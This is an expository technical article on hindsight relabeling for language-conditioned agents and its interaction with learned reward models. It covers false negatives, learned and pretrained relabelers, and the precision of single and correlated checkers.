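# Relabeling Failed Attempts with Instructions They Did Satisfy, and Its Effect on Reward Models

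## Failed attempts, instructions and reward models

Hindsight relabeling trains agents to follow instructions by reusing an attempt that failed at one instruction as a successful example of a different one. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a simulated room, or a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is told "Put the green container in the bowl" and puts the tape in the bowl instead. The attempt fails, but it is a good demonstration of how to put the tape in the bowl, and anyone who watches the video can write down the instruction it would have satisfied.

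Relabeling comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. The simplest reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 for anything else. An untrained agent almost never completes the task, so it gets long runs of zeros, which give it nothing to learn from. Relabeling some of these failed attempts with instructions they did satisfy changes their reward to 1, so the agent can learn from the same data.

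Many systems also learn the reward. They train a second model, the reward model, on attempts that match an instruction and attempts that do not, so failed attempts are useful as negative examples. A failed attempt can therefore be either relabeled or used as a negative example, and it isn't obvious that using it one way leaves it suitable for the other.

### The satisfaction test

An attempt, written τ, is the sequence of observations and actions an agent produces while following one instruction. It is also called a "trajectory" or "rollout". For example, it might consist of a camera image, a motor command, the next image, and so on. The commanded instruction, g, is the instruction the agent had during the attempt. The policy is the model that chooses the actions based on the agent's observations and the instruction.

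The satisfaction test, f(τ, g), equals 1 if the attempt τ truly satisfies the instruction g and 0 if it does not. After the attempt, a relabeler, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, writes a hindsight instruction, g', describing something the attempt did achieve. If the description is correct, f(τ, g') = 1.

f is the truth of the matter, which doesn't mean that anyone can compute it. In a simulator with a small vocabulary, a programmer can write the test by hand. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, point out that this amounts to writing a full interpreter for the instruction language. Their example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can lie anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, with blue blocks scattered around it, and the test has to accept every such arrangement.

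Testing whether an attempt satisfied an instruction must also take the whole attempt into account. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the instruction "pick up a box in front of you". At the end the agent is holding a box, but its last view doesn't show where the box was at the start. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, compare only the first and last images, which is enough for "open the right drawer". They acknowledge that this comparison cannot handle an instruction to close the drawer slowly.

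### Hindsight experience replay

The original method, introduced by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), did not use language. The paper starts with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard learning algorithm treats the shot as a failure, but a person can also conclude that it would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

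Their main experiments use a simulated robot arm that must move a box or a puck to a target. The goal is a point in three-dimensional space, and the attempt succeeds if the object ends up within a fixed distance of that point. The relabeler only has to read the object's final position from the simulator and record it as the new goal, which the attempt satisfies by definition. In general, the method needs a mapping m from states to goals such that every state s satisfies the goal m(s). When goals are positions, m copies the object's three coordinates from the state.

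The agent makes an attempt under goal g and stores every step in a memory, together with g and the reward that g implies. It then stores the same steps again with the new goal g' and a recomputed reward. Training draws on both copies, which requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the agent chose for some other purpose. Relabeling works because the goal affects what the agent does but not the physics, so the same push moves a box the same distance under either goal.

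Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabeling on a toy problem in which each action flips one bit in a row and the agent is penalized unless the row matches a target. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flipping will not find the target. Deep Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it. On the robot arm, the base algorithm failed at all three tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing) without relabeling and solved all three almost perfectly with it. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to the observations.

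Even the first version of the method depended on keeping failures labeled as failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept every attempt in memory with its original goal and bad reward, alongside the relabeled copies. When they varied the ratio of relabeled to ordinary data, performance got worse above eight to one because too little ordinary data was left.

### When the goal is a sentence

When the goal is a sentence instead of a target position, the mapping m is no longer available. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) identify two separate obstacles in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*.

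One difficulty is that the mapping from states to the instructions they satisfy is unknown. A final camera image doesn't include an instruction that could be used as the new label. Andrychowicz and colleagues assumed that a satisfied goal is easy to find for any state, and called the assumption "not very restrictive". This is reasonable when goals are coordinates, but false when they are written in English. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) add in *HIGhER* that language can express goals no position could encode, such as "fetch a ball that is not blue".

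The other obstacle is that many instructions can describe the same attempt. An agent that has lifted a banana has satisfied both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, describe an agent standing at a blue torch that is also the largest blue object in the room. In an example from Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, one person would say that the agent went to the kitchen and washed the dishes, and another that it cleaned the dishes on the dining table. One instruction can also describe several different outcomes. Nair and colleagues observe that "pick up the marker" covers picking up the blue marker and picking up the green one.

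Someone or something therefore has to write the new instruction, and relabelers range from people to a game's internal records to learned models. When a model writes it, f(τ, g') = 1 is no longer true by construction but is a judgment that can be mistaken. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels the failed runs of language-model agents, defines a valid hindsight goal as one for which the observations support every factual claim the goal implies and two language-model judges are each sufficiently confident that the run successfully demonstrates it. These checks are a reasonable stand-in for f, but the two judges can agree and both be wrong.

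A dataset usually records only one or a few of the instructions that an attempt satisfies. If an instruction is missing from the record, that isn't evidence that the attempt failed to satisfy it.

For example, a robot faces a red ball, a blue ball and a box, and there are four instructions: A, "put the red ball in the box"; B, "put the blue ball in the box"; C, "put a ball in the box"; and D, "move something". The robot makes four attempts. The last four columns give the value of f.

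| Attempt | Commanded instruction | What the robot does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ1 | A | puts the blue ball in the box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| τ2 | A | nudges the red ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| τ3 | B | puts the red ball in the box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| τ4 | A | does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four attempts fail their commanded instruction, so a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives them all 0, although they are not equally worthless. τ1 and τ3 each satisfy three of the four instructions, τ2 satisfies one, and τ4 satisfies none. If the goals were positions instead, even τ4 would have received a new goal, the spot where the ball was already lying.

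### The reward model as a classifier

When nobody can write f down, it may still be possible to learn an approximation of it from examples, called a reward model. The reward model takes an attempt and an instruction and returns a number between 0 and 1, written D(τ, g), for how likely the two are to match. (D is the usual letter in the literature. It means the reward model when followed by parentheses or a star, and the instruction "move something" when alone.) The policy can then train on this number instead of a hand-written reward.

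Each training example pairs an attempt with an instruction and is labeled positive if they match and negative if they don't. Nair and colleagues chose a classifier over a model that predicts a single correct sentence or outcome because a classifier can accept many sentences for one attempt and many attempts for one sentence, as the table above requires.

The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss:

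L(D) = E₊( −log D(τ, g) ) + E₋( −log(1 − D(τ, g)) )

E₊ is the average over positive pairs and E₋ the average over negative pairs. For a positive pair, the loss −log D is zero when the model outputs 1 and grows without limit as the output falls toward 0, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. For a negative pair, the loss is zero when the model outputs 0 and grows without limit as the output rises toward 1.

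It is worth working out which output makes this loss as small as possible, because most of the trouble with negatives follows from the answer. Let P₊ be the density of a given pair among the positives, roughly how often it turns up there, and P₋ its density among the negatives. That pair contributes −P₊ log D − P₋ log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives P₊/D = P₋/(1 − D), and therefore

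D* = P₊ / (P₊ + P₋)

Goodfellow et al. (2014) proved this result in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for a classifier that separates real data from a model's imitations, and it applies here unchanged. A pair three times as dense among the positives as among the negatives scores 0.75, and a pair equally dense in both scores 0.5. The formula assumes that the two classes carry equal weight, as they do in *I-FailSense* (2025), a system for detecting robot failures whose training pairs are exactly half positive. If the negatives carried three times the weight, the equally dense pair would score 0.25.

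f appears nowhere in the formula. The ideal reward model reproduces the labels, in proportion to how often each label occurs. If every label is right, then no pair is ever on both sides, and D* equals f on every pair in the data. If some labels are wrong, D* can land anywhere in between, and more training only brings the model closer to the wrong number. For a pair that occurs on neither side, the loss imposes nothing at all, and the output depends on how the network happens to generalize from similar pairs.

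### Where the negatives come from

Researchers can easily get positive pairs by recording an expert carrying out an instruction or by having people describe what a robot did. Negative pairs take more thought because hardly anyone collects datasets of instructions not being followed.

Adversarial reward learning gets its negative examples from the agent itself. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the scheme for single tasks without instructions. The policy makes some attempts, and the reward model, called the discriminator in this setting, takes a training step toward distinguishing them from expert demonstrations. The policy then takes a step toward behavior that the discriminator classifies as expert, and the cycle repeats. In Ho and Ermon's notation, the discriminator's output D is high on the policy's behavior and acts as a cost, but most later work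 on instructions reverses this so that a high output means good behavior. Bahdanau and colleagues, Żołna and colleagues, and Zhou and Small all add the instruction as an input. They use demonstrations with their instructions as positives and the policy's own attempts, paired with the instructions it was following, as negatives.

An own-instruction negative pairs an attempt τ with the instruction g that the policy was given. These negatives are useful because they include the mistakes the current policy makes. If the policy finds an easy behavior that the reward model wrongly scores as success, that behavior soon appears among the negatives. But every own-instruction pair is labeled a mismatch, whether or not the attempt succeeded. As the policy improves, it satisfies more of its instructions, and more of the pairs become false negatives. These are pairs labeled as mismatches although f(τ,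 g) = 1, and they harm training.

The alternative is to pair an attempt with an instruction from a different attempt, which makes a swapped negative. Żołna and colleagues call the technique "fake conditioning" and draw the new instruction at random from all the others in the pool. *I-FailSense* draws it from the same category of task, so that a lifting attempt gets another lifting instruction and the model has to attend to which object moved. *RoboReward* (2026), a recent family of reward models for robots, pairs successful attempts with both plainly wrong and nearly right instructions, and also cuts successful attempts short to produce examples of partial progress. Swapped negatives can be made however good or bad the policy is, but they are valid only if the attempt doesn't satisfy the borrowed instruction, and usually nobody checks this.

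In the table, the own-instruction negatives are (τ1, A), (τ2, A), (τ3, B) and (τ4, A), and all four are correct. Swapping the instructions of τ1 and τ3 gives (τ1, B) and (τ3, A), which are both false negatives because each robot did what the other was told to do. Pairing τ2 with B would have given a correct negative.

### What relabeling does to a pair

In τ1, the robot was given instruction A but boxed the blue ball, so the data contain the pair (τ1, A) with a negative label. A relabeler watches the attempt and writes instruction B, which adds a second pair, (τ1, B), with a positive label.

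Relabeling doesn't change the original pair, (τ1, A). The red ball is still outside the box, f(τ1, A) is still 0, and the pair is as good a negative as before. With both pairs in the training set, the ideal output is 1 for (τ1, B) and 0 for (τ1, A), because D* depends on each pair separately. Writers often say that relabeling turns failures into successes, or negatives into positives. This shorthand is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the instruction changed along with the label. Xu and colleagues show the changed instruction in their notation, where a zero-reward sample (τ, g) yields a successful example (τ, g').

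Taking the shorthand literally can lead to two mistakes. One is to flip the label on (τ1, A) itself, which creates a false positive and trains the reward model to accept a blue ball when the instruction specifies a red one. The other is to move τ1 to the positives and drop (τ1, A) from the negatives, in the belief that the attempt has now been "used". This leaves no wrong label, but it throws away a correct example of failure, and relabeling doesn't require dropping it. Zhou and Small's algorithm, for example, stores each attempt with both instructions. It draws positives from the memory under the relabeled instruction and negatives from the same memory under the original one.

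Labels conflict only when the same pair appears as both a positive and a negative. This would happen if the relabeler added (τ1, B) as a positive and a random swap with τ3 added it as a negative. If the pair had equal density among the positives and the negatives, the ideal output for it would be 0.5, even though τ1 fully satisfies B.

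## How a new instruction is written

In practice, a relabeler has to write the new instruction itself, using only a simulator's internal state, some camera images or a text log. It has no list like the one in the table, from which it could pick B, C or D for τ1. The methods differ mostly in what they assume is already available for writing the instruction.

### Describers that read the simulator

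The strongest assumption is that a program can detect what happened and describe it in words. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) makes this assumption in a method called hindsight expert instruction replay, or HEIR. A simulated robot arm faces two objects and gets an instruction such as "reach the green cube". If the arm touches the blue cube instead, the simulator registers the contact and a hard-coded generator writes "reach the blue cube". If the arm touches nothing, HEIR writes no new instruction. The new instruction is true by construction, just as a new target position was in the original method.

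In this setup, the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it touches the right object, when it receives 0. In the relabeled copy, HEIR sets the reward to 0 at the moment of contact and to −0.9 at the other steps it selects. It doesn't test whether the new instruction is satisfied, since the program already records which object the arm touched.

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar "language supervisor", which lists statements about a scene, and a function that checks whether each statement is true of the current state. At every step the algorithm records which statements are not yet true, so that it can credit the agent only for those that become true during the attempt. For example, the agent gets no credit for a ball that was already in the right place at the start.

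### A generator trained on successes

Outside a simulator, there is usually no program that can write an instruction to match a final state, and inside one, somebody has to write that program. *HIGhER* replaces it with a neural network that learns to write instructions from the agent's own successes. When the agent does what it was told, it gets a reward, which confirms that its final state matches its instruction. The algorithm saves each of these pairs and trains the network to reproduce the instruction from the final state, one word at a time. When the agent fails, the network takes the final state it reached and writes the instruction that would normally go with a state like that.

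*Self-Educated Language Agent with Hindsight Experience Replay for Instruction Following*, an earlier workshop version by Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, describes the test environment. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with ten objects. Each object has a shade, a size, a color and a type, which gives 300 possible objects. A typical instruction is "Go get a tiny light blue ball." The episode ends when the agent picks up any object, or after 40 steps.

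An untrained generator would attach random sentences to the attempts, so *HIGhER* starts relabeling only after about 1,000 successes. The generator then gets all four attributes right about 18% of the time, and this eventually rises to 78%. In the workshop version, the agent's success rate began to rise when the generator was only 20% accurate. An agent with a perfect describer picked up the right object 35% of the time, and the agent with the learned generator ended up nearly as good. The same learning algorithm without relabeling stayed close to random.

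These accuracies understate how good the generator is, because one wrong attribute makes the whole instruction wrong. Cideron and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent and equally common in all four attributes, 20% accuracy means each attribute is right about 67% of the time (0.2^(1/4)). By the same calculation, 78% accuracy means each attribute is right about 94% of the time.

The method works because learning to name an object is easier than learning to fetch it. A thousand successes were enough to train a usable generator, while the agent without relabeling still had no usable policy after three million steps. Once relabeling starts, better instructions improve the policy, which then succeeds more often and produces more pairs to improve the generator.

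Cideron and colleagues note that failed attempts could serve as negative examples for the generator, but they train it only on positive examples, so it has no way to output that nothing happened. If an episode runs out of time before the agent picks anything up, the generator still produces a new instruction for it. This happens in τ4, which satisfies none of the instructions in the table.

### The reward for a relabeled attempt

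How much these mistakes matter depends on the relabeled copy's reward. The algorithm could give the copy a reward of 1, assuming the new instruction is correct, or it could re-score the copy by using the environment's true reward function to test whether the attempt satisfies the new instruction. Suppose the generator wrongly writes A, "put the red ball in the box", for τ1. If the copy gets a reward of 1, the policy learns to put the blue ball in the box when the instruction asks for the red one. Re-scoring would correctly give the copy a reward of 0.

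Descriptions of *HIGhER* conflict on what reward a relabeled episode gets. According to the abstract, the algorithm relabels the episode with a positive reward, which suggests that the reward is simply set to 1. In the pseudocode, at least in the expanded version that Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) give in *ETHER*, the algorithm copies the failed episode, replaces g with the generated instruction g', and sets the reward at every step to f(s, g'), where s is the state the step leads to. The environment supplies f, and Denamganaï and colleagues criticize *HIGhER* for depending on it. The workshop paper instead gives a formula that copies the old rewards unchanged. This must be a mistake, since the copies of a failed episode would then contain only zeros and relabeling would be pointless.

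So the algorithm in the pseudocode re-scores. Röder and colleagues report that the code is not public, so it's hard to confirm that the experiments did the same.

The main evidence that relabeling tolerates bad instructions is the noise test in *HIGhER*, which deliberately corrupts the hindsight instructions. When each of the four attributes was wrong half of the time, the agent kept about 80% of the performance it had with perfect instructions, although only about 6% (0.5⁴) of the instructions were entirely correct.

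If every copy got a reward of 1, then about 94% of the relabeled attempts were false positives, and the agent learned from them anyway. To see how this is possible, suppose there are six colors, and a wrong color is equally likely to be any of the other five. The word "blue" then appears in half of the instructions written for blue objects and in a tenth of those written for objects of any other given color, so it is five times as common with blue objects as with red ones. The same is true of the other attributes. An agent that only has to choose the best match among ten objects can do fairly well with that difference.

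If the copies were re-scored, the 94% were correctly labeled as failures and there were no false positives. In that case, the test shows only that relabeling still helps when it produces few extra successes.

The results fit a reward of 1 better, despite the pseudocode. An agent that picks up one of ten objects at random is right about one time in ten, and the agent without relabeling learned almost nothing from such successes. Re-scoring would have turned only about 6% of the failures into successes. That is fewer than the agent already had by chance, and they seem too few to have brought it to 80% of full performance. Cideron and colleagues also attribute their own agent's tolerance of noise to its "disentangling noisy goals" without knowing which attributes are correct, which would hardly be necessary if the true reward function had already rejected the wrong instructions. This evidence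 is indirect, though, and until someone establishes how the copies were scored, the noise test is only weak evidence that false positives can be tolerated.

In a separate test, Röder and colleagues compare HEIR with their own learned generator, HIPSS. Like *HIGhER*, HIPSS trains on the agent's successes, but it takes the whole sequence of states as input instead of only the last one. It also relabels an attempt only if the arm touched the wrong object, so it never has to describe an attempt in which nothing happened. They write that relabeled attempts get the success reward without re-scoring, although their pseudocode also copies the old reward.

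In the hardest setting, with nine colors, three shapes and 81 possible instructions, the agent's success rate was about 65% with HIPSS, 40% without relabeling and 30% with HEIR. HIPSS did best even though its learned generator got only about 70% to 85% of its words right. More surprisingly, HEIR did worse than no relabeling even though its descriptions are never wrong.

Röder and colleagues suggest that the learned instructions were more varied and that their errors made the policy more robust. They also point to hindsight bias. An arm that heads for the green cube and bumps into the blue one has reached the blue cube, but a policy told to reach the blue cube would have moved differently, so the relabeled attempt is an odd demonstration. Hindsight bias can't be the whole explanation, because HIPSS relabels the same kind of accident. The comparison also rests on five runs per method, and the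 ranking isn't consistent. With nine colors and one shape, HEIR averaged higher, at 41% to HIPSS's 37%. These results are too weak to show that wrong instructions are better than right ones, but a policy can evidently learn despite some wrong instructions, and correct ones don't guarantee an improvement.

### Before the first success

A generator that learns from successes has nothing to learn from until the agent succeeds, which is known as the cold start problem. All four attempts in the table fail, so *HIGhER* would have no training pairs and couldn't write B for τ1, even if B is obvious to a person watching. On the grid, an agent that picks up objects at random needs about 10,000 episodes to collect 1,000 successes. If random behavior completed a task once in a million episodes, it would need a billion. This kind of generator is therefore unavailable when successes are rare, which is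 when relabeling is supposed to help most.

Denamganaï and colleagues try to solve this problem and also to do without the environment's truth test. Their simplest replacement is to run the generator on every state in the attempt and give a reward wherever its sentence matches the one it writes for the final state. They concede that this wrongly assumes each state has only one correct instruction. If the generator writes "pick up the blue ball" for one state and "pick up a ball" for the next, both can be true, but the test treats them as a mismatch.

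A variant adds negative examples to the generator's training. If an earlier state had satisfied the instruction, the environment would have given the reward then, so the states before a success are safe to use as negatives. Denamganaï and colleagues train the generator to output an end-of-sentence symbol for these states, in effect an empty instruction. Neither version helped much. After 200,000 observations on a similar pick-up task, the base algorithm succeeded 16.5% of the time, the simple version 14.8%, and the best version with negatives 18.1%. When the researchers changed how they trained the agent's memory, the simple version did better than the one with the most negatives, so these differences are probably mostly noise.

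The full method, ETHER, adds a game between two networks. A "speaker" receives an image from the agent's experience and produces a message of up to ten symbols. A "listener" receives the message and 32 images, and must pick the image the speaker was given. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and the networks develop a shared language because winning the game requires one.

The game addresses the cold start because it can use every state the agent visits, whether or not the agent succeeds. ETHER starts relabeling once the networks play the game well enough, without waiting for a number of successes. The speaker then writes the hindsight instruction, and the listener tests whether each state satisfies it by scoring how well they match. Because both networks train on all states, ETHER can also relabel the middle of an attempt, while HIGhER can relabel only final states because its generator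 trains only on those.

Denamganaï and colleagues compute the output of the listener's test with a softmax, which converts the scores of the candidate images into probabilities that sum to 1. With only one candidate, the probability is 1 for every message, so the formula can't serve as a test. They describe a version with an extra "none of these" option, which would fix this, but their main results come from the version without it. The test in those experiments must therefore have used something other than the printed formula, such as the raw score.

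The invented language also has to match the language of the instructions. ETHER trains the speaker on successful pairs when there are any, as *HIGhER* does. An agent told to pick up the green key tends to see green things and keys along the way, even if it fails, and a variant called ETHER+ also makes use of this. ETHER+ moves the representation of each word in the instruction closer to the images from that attempt, and moves the representations of other words away from them.

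ETHER and ETHER+ both succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the base algorithm. But the speaker hardly learned the language of the instructions. It used the color word of some visible object in 9% of cases in ETHER, which is close to chance, and in 33% of cases in ETHER+. It never used a correct shape word in either version, so it could not have written "pick up the blue ball" for an agent holding a blue ball.

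It is therefore doubtful that good hindsight instructions produced the gain. The two networks share their visual layers with the policy, so playing the game may have improved the agent's vision. Denamganaï and colleagues cite this kind of benefit as one reason they expected an improvement, but they don't test an agent that plays the game without relabeling, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each. ETHER shows how to start relabeling without any successes, but it doesn't show that the instructions it writes early on are useful.

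### Pretrained models as relabelers

A model pretrained on internet data avoids the cold start more simply, because it can recognize a banana before the agent has lifted one. Sumers and colleagues use Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter vision-language model that takes images and text and produces text. Their agent moves through a simulated house and already knows how to lift things, but not the names of the ten objects in the test. They give it the instruction "Lift an object" about 10,000 times, show Flamingo the last image of each attempt, and ask what the object is. They then add "Lift a" before the answer to form a new instruction, and train the agent to imitate the attempt when given that instruction.

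These attempts technically succeeded, because lifting any object satisfies "Lift an object". Relabeling replaces that vague instruction with a more precise one. After this training, the agent lifted the object it was told to lift 64.4% of the time, up from 7.1%. With perfect labels from the simulator, it did so 97.9% of the time.

Only 54.7% of Flamingo's answers contained the right name, so Sumers and colleagues added 32 labeled example images to the prompt. This raised the share to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell to 52.9%. Without examples, the wrong answers were mostly irrelevant. Flamingo might call a racket a ping pong paddle, but that label does little harm because nobody tells the agent to lift a ping pong paddle. The examples taught Flamingo which ten names to expect, and it answered with one of them when it was uncertain. Labeling an attempt that lifted a plane as "Lift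 a car" teaches the agent the wrong response to an instruction it will actually receive.

They describe the difference in terms of precision, the share of labels that are correct among those that name any of the ten objects. Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, precision affected success nearly ten times as much as accuracy did. Discarding the half of Flamingo's labels with the lowest confidence raised the success rate from 52.9% to 78.6% with examples, but only from 64.4% to 66.1% without them. So giving no usable instruction is better than guessing, at least when there are plenty of attempts to spare.

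A text-only model can also relabel an attempt if the attempt is given as text. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They convert each attempt into a list of text observations and actions, and ask a language model what instruction the agent was following. The model proposes several instructions, and the algorithm scores each one by its similarity to what happened at every step. The algorithm adds the new instructions to the pool from which the agent gets its next commands, so the relabeler also influences what the agent practices.

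The agent learned to complete about 10 of the game's 22 standard tasks at least some of the time, compared with fewer than four for the alternatives, including one that used the game's true rewards. True rewards don't help with a task the agent never completes, while relabeling can reward simpler things it does on the way there. Relabeling made the agent worse at "wake up", which has little in common with the other tasks and which Zhang and colleagues think the agent practiced too rarely. They also found that the language model can misread long attempts, so their system still depends partly on instructions written by fixed rules.

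*AgentHER* separates finding out what happened from writing the instruction. In its example, an agent compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The search has failed, but the comparison is complete and correct. A set of rules or a language model first lists what the run achieved and the names and numbers the agent observed. Another language model then writes a new request from this list, using the original request only as a guide to style. The list makes it harder for the model to invent a plausible-sounding achievement.

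The instructions a relabeler can write also depend on how much of the attempt it receives. The last image can show which object a robot lifted, but not which way the robot went around a table. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model to describe the route an agent took, not only where it ended up. Xu and colleagues also use a vision-language model to relabel a robot's attempts during training.

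### How specific to be

A relabeler that makes no mistakes still has to choose among true instructions. B, C and D are all true of τ1, but a model would learn different things from each. With B, "put the blue ball in the box", the attempt is an example of choosing the blue ball and of putting something in a box. With C, "put a ball in the box", the color doesn't matter. With D, "move something", a nudge would have been enough, so nearly everything the robot did was unnecessary.

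If the relabeler writes B for τ1 and A for τ3, the two instructions differ only in the words "blue" and "red", and the two attempts differ only in which ball ends up in the box, so the policy can learn what the color words mean. If the relabeler writes C for both, the policy learns that either ball will do. This is right for C, but it doesn't help a robot later told to follow A. If the relabeler writes D for τ1, τ2 and τ3, the policy can't even learn that putting a ball in the box differs from nudging it.

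Specific instructions have drawbacks too. They are wrong more often because they mention more attributes. A generator that gets each attribute right 94% of the time gets all four right only 78% of the time. Each specific instruction also comes up less often. On the grid with 300 possible objects, the agent will pick up many balls before it picks up a second tiny light blue one.

The generator in *HIGhER* copies the style of its training instructions, so the level of detail is not chosen explicitly. If the training instructions name four attributes, the relabeled ones do too. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the statements that the attempt satisfied and adds a label with the full name of any object that moved, such as "large rubber red ball". Zhou and Small use a variational goal generator, which can produce several instructions for the same attempt.

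When a pretrained model writes the new instruction, the prompt can control what the instruction describes. Sumers and colleagues labeled one set of attempts twice, asking Flamingo once what the object was and once what color it was. An agent trained on the names followed instructions with names 83.0% of the time, and one trained on the colors followed instructions with colors 80.6% of the time, with chance at about 20% for both. They could also teach categories that aren't visible in the image. In a separate set of attempts, the agent lifted one of ten food and toy items. The researchers told Flamingo which items a fictional John Doe likes, then had it relabel each attempt as lifting something he likes or hates. The agent then chose correctly 76.7% of the time when he liked all the food and none of the toys, but 64.2% of the time when his tastes were arbitrary, with chance at 50%.

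A relabeler that only has to write true instructions can always write a very general one, like D. *AgentHER* guards against this by requiring the new request to be about as complex as the original, so a long comparison of suppliers can't become "visit a website". An instruction as general as D also makes a poor swapped negative for a reward model, because it is true of many other attempts.

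## How the new instruction is checked against the attempt

A wrong hindsight instruction gives the reward model a false positive, as when the robot put the blue ball in the box but the attempt is relabeled "put the red ball in the box." To prevent this, many systems add a checker that takes the attempt and the proposed instruction and accepts or rejects the pair. The checker can be a rule, a person or another model.

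### What a checker adds

Let c be the share of proposed instructions that are right. The checker accepts a right instruction with probability t and a wrong one with probability u. The share of accepted instructions that are right, called the precision, is

precision = ct / (ct + (1 − c)u)

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 proposed instructions are right, and that a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It keeps 630 right instructions and 60 wrong ones, so it keeps 69% of the proposals, and 91% of those are right. If a second checker has the same acceptance rates and makes mistakes independently of the first, requiring both to accept leaves 567 right instructions and 12 wrong ones. This raises the share of kept instructions that are right to 98%, but only 58% of the proposals are kept.

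The effect is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of right instructions for each wrong one. The odds start at 7 to 3, or about 2.3, and each independent checker multiplies them by t/u, here 4.5, so they rise to 10.5 after one checker and about 47 after two. Since only the ratio matters, lowering u, the rate at which a checker accepts wrong instructions, usually helps more than raising t, the rate at which it accepts right ones. With a single checker, halving u to 0.1 would increase precision from 91% to 95%, while raising t to 1 would increase it only to 92%.

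The second checker removes 48 wrong instructions and 63 right ones. If every right instruction does the same amount of good and every wrong one the same amount of harm, the checker is worth adding only if a wrong instruction does at least 1.3 times (63/48) as much harm as a right one does good. The evidence on harm is mixed. Discarding half of the labels improved Sumers and colleagues' agents, but the noise test in *HIGhER* suggests that a policy can tolerate many wrong instructions.

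### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker may make the same mistakes as the relabeler. If a model misreads a log and writes an instruction based on the misreading, the same model will probably misread the log again when it checks the instruction. It will then accept more of the wrong instructions that the relabeler tends to write, which raises u. If u is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the precision in the example falls from 91% to 81%.

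Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 language models that solved problems and checked solutions. They measure a checker's value as its precision minus the solver's accuracy, a difference of 21 points in the example above. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by a model of another family. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or their own family.

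Two checkers can also make the same mistakes. If they are copies of the same model and always agree, the second adds nothing. More generally, if each accepts a wrong instruction with probability u and their verdicts on wrong instructions have correlation ρ, both accept a wrong one with probability u² + ρu(1 − u). If their verdicts were independent, this would be u². Replacing u with t, the probability that each accepts a right instruction, gives the probability that both accept a right one.

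In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such correlations by having models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using 0.56 in the example gives a precision of 94%, so adding the second checker improves precision only about 40% as much as it would if the checker were independent. This is a rough guide because the correlation comes from a different task.

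Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles asking whether a log supports an instruction. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so agents' logs may be easier to judge.

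*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and also among more accurate models. Picking the two best models available may therefore mean picking two that make many of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%.

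### A judge from another model family

*AgentHER* checks each new instruction with a model from a different family than the one that wrote it. The first of its four stages sorts failed runs by type and discards those with nothing usable, such as crashes, or with serious faults, such as invented observations. The second lists what the run achieved. In the third, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes a new instruction from that list and states its confidence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B then compares the instruction with the full run. Both models' confidence must reach 0.5, and GPT-4o mini gets up to three tries. The last stage formats the accepted pairs for training.

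Liang Ding, who developed the system, calls both models judges, but GPT-4o mini writes the requests it judges, so Qwen is the only independent check. The pseudocode sometimes skips that check. If no request passes both models, the algorithm falls back on one that GPT-4o mini rated valid with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, without checking it with Qwen. The algorithm can therefore accept a request that Qwen hasn't checked after Qwen rejects one that GPT-4o mini rated with higher confidence. Ding doesn't report how often this happens.

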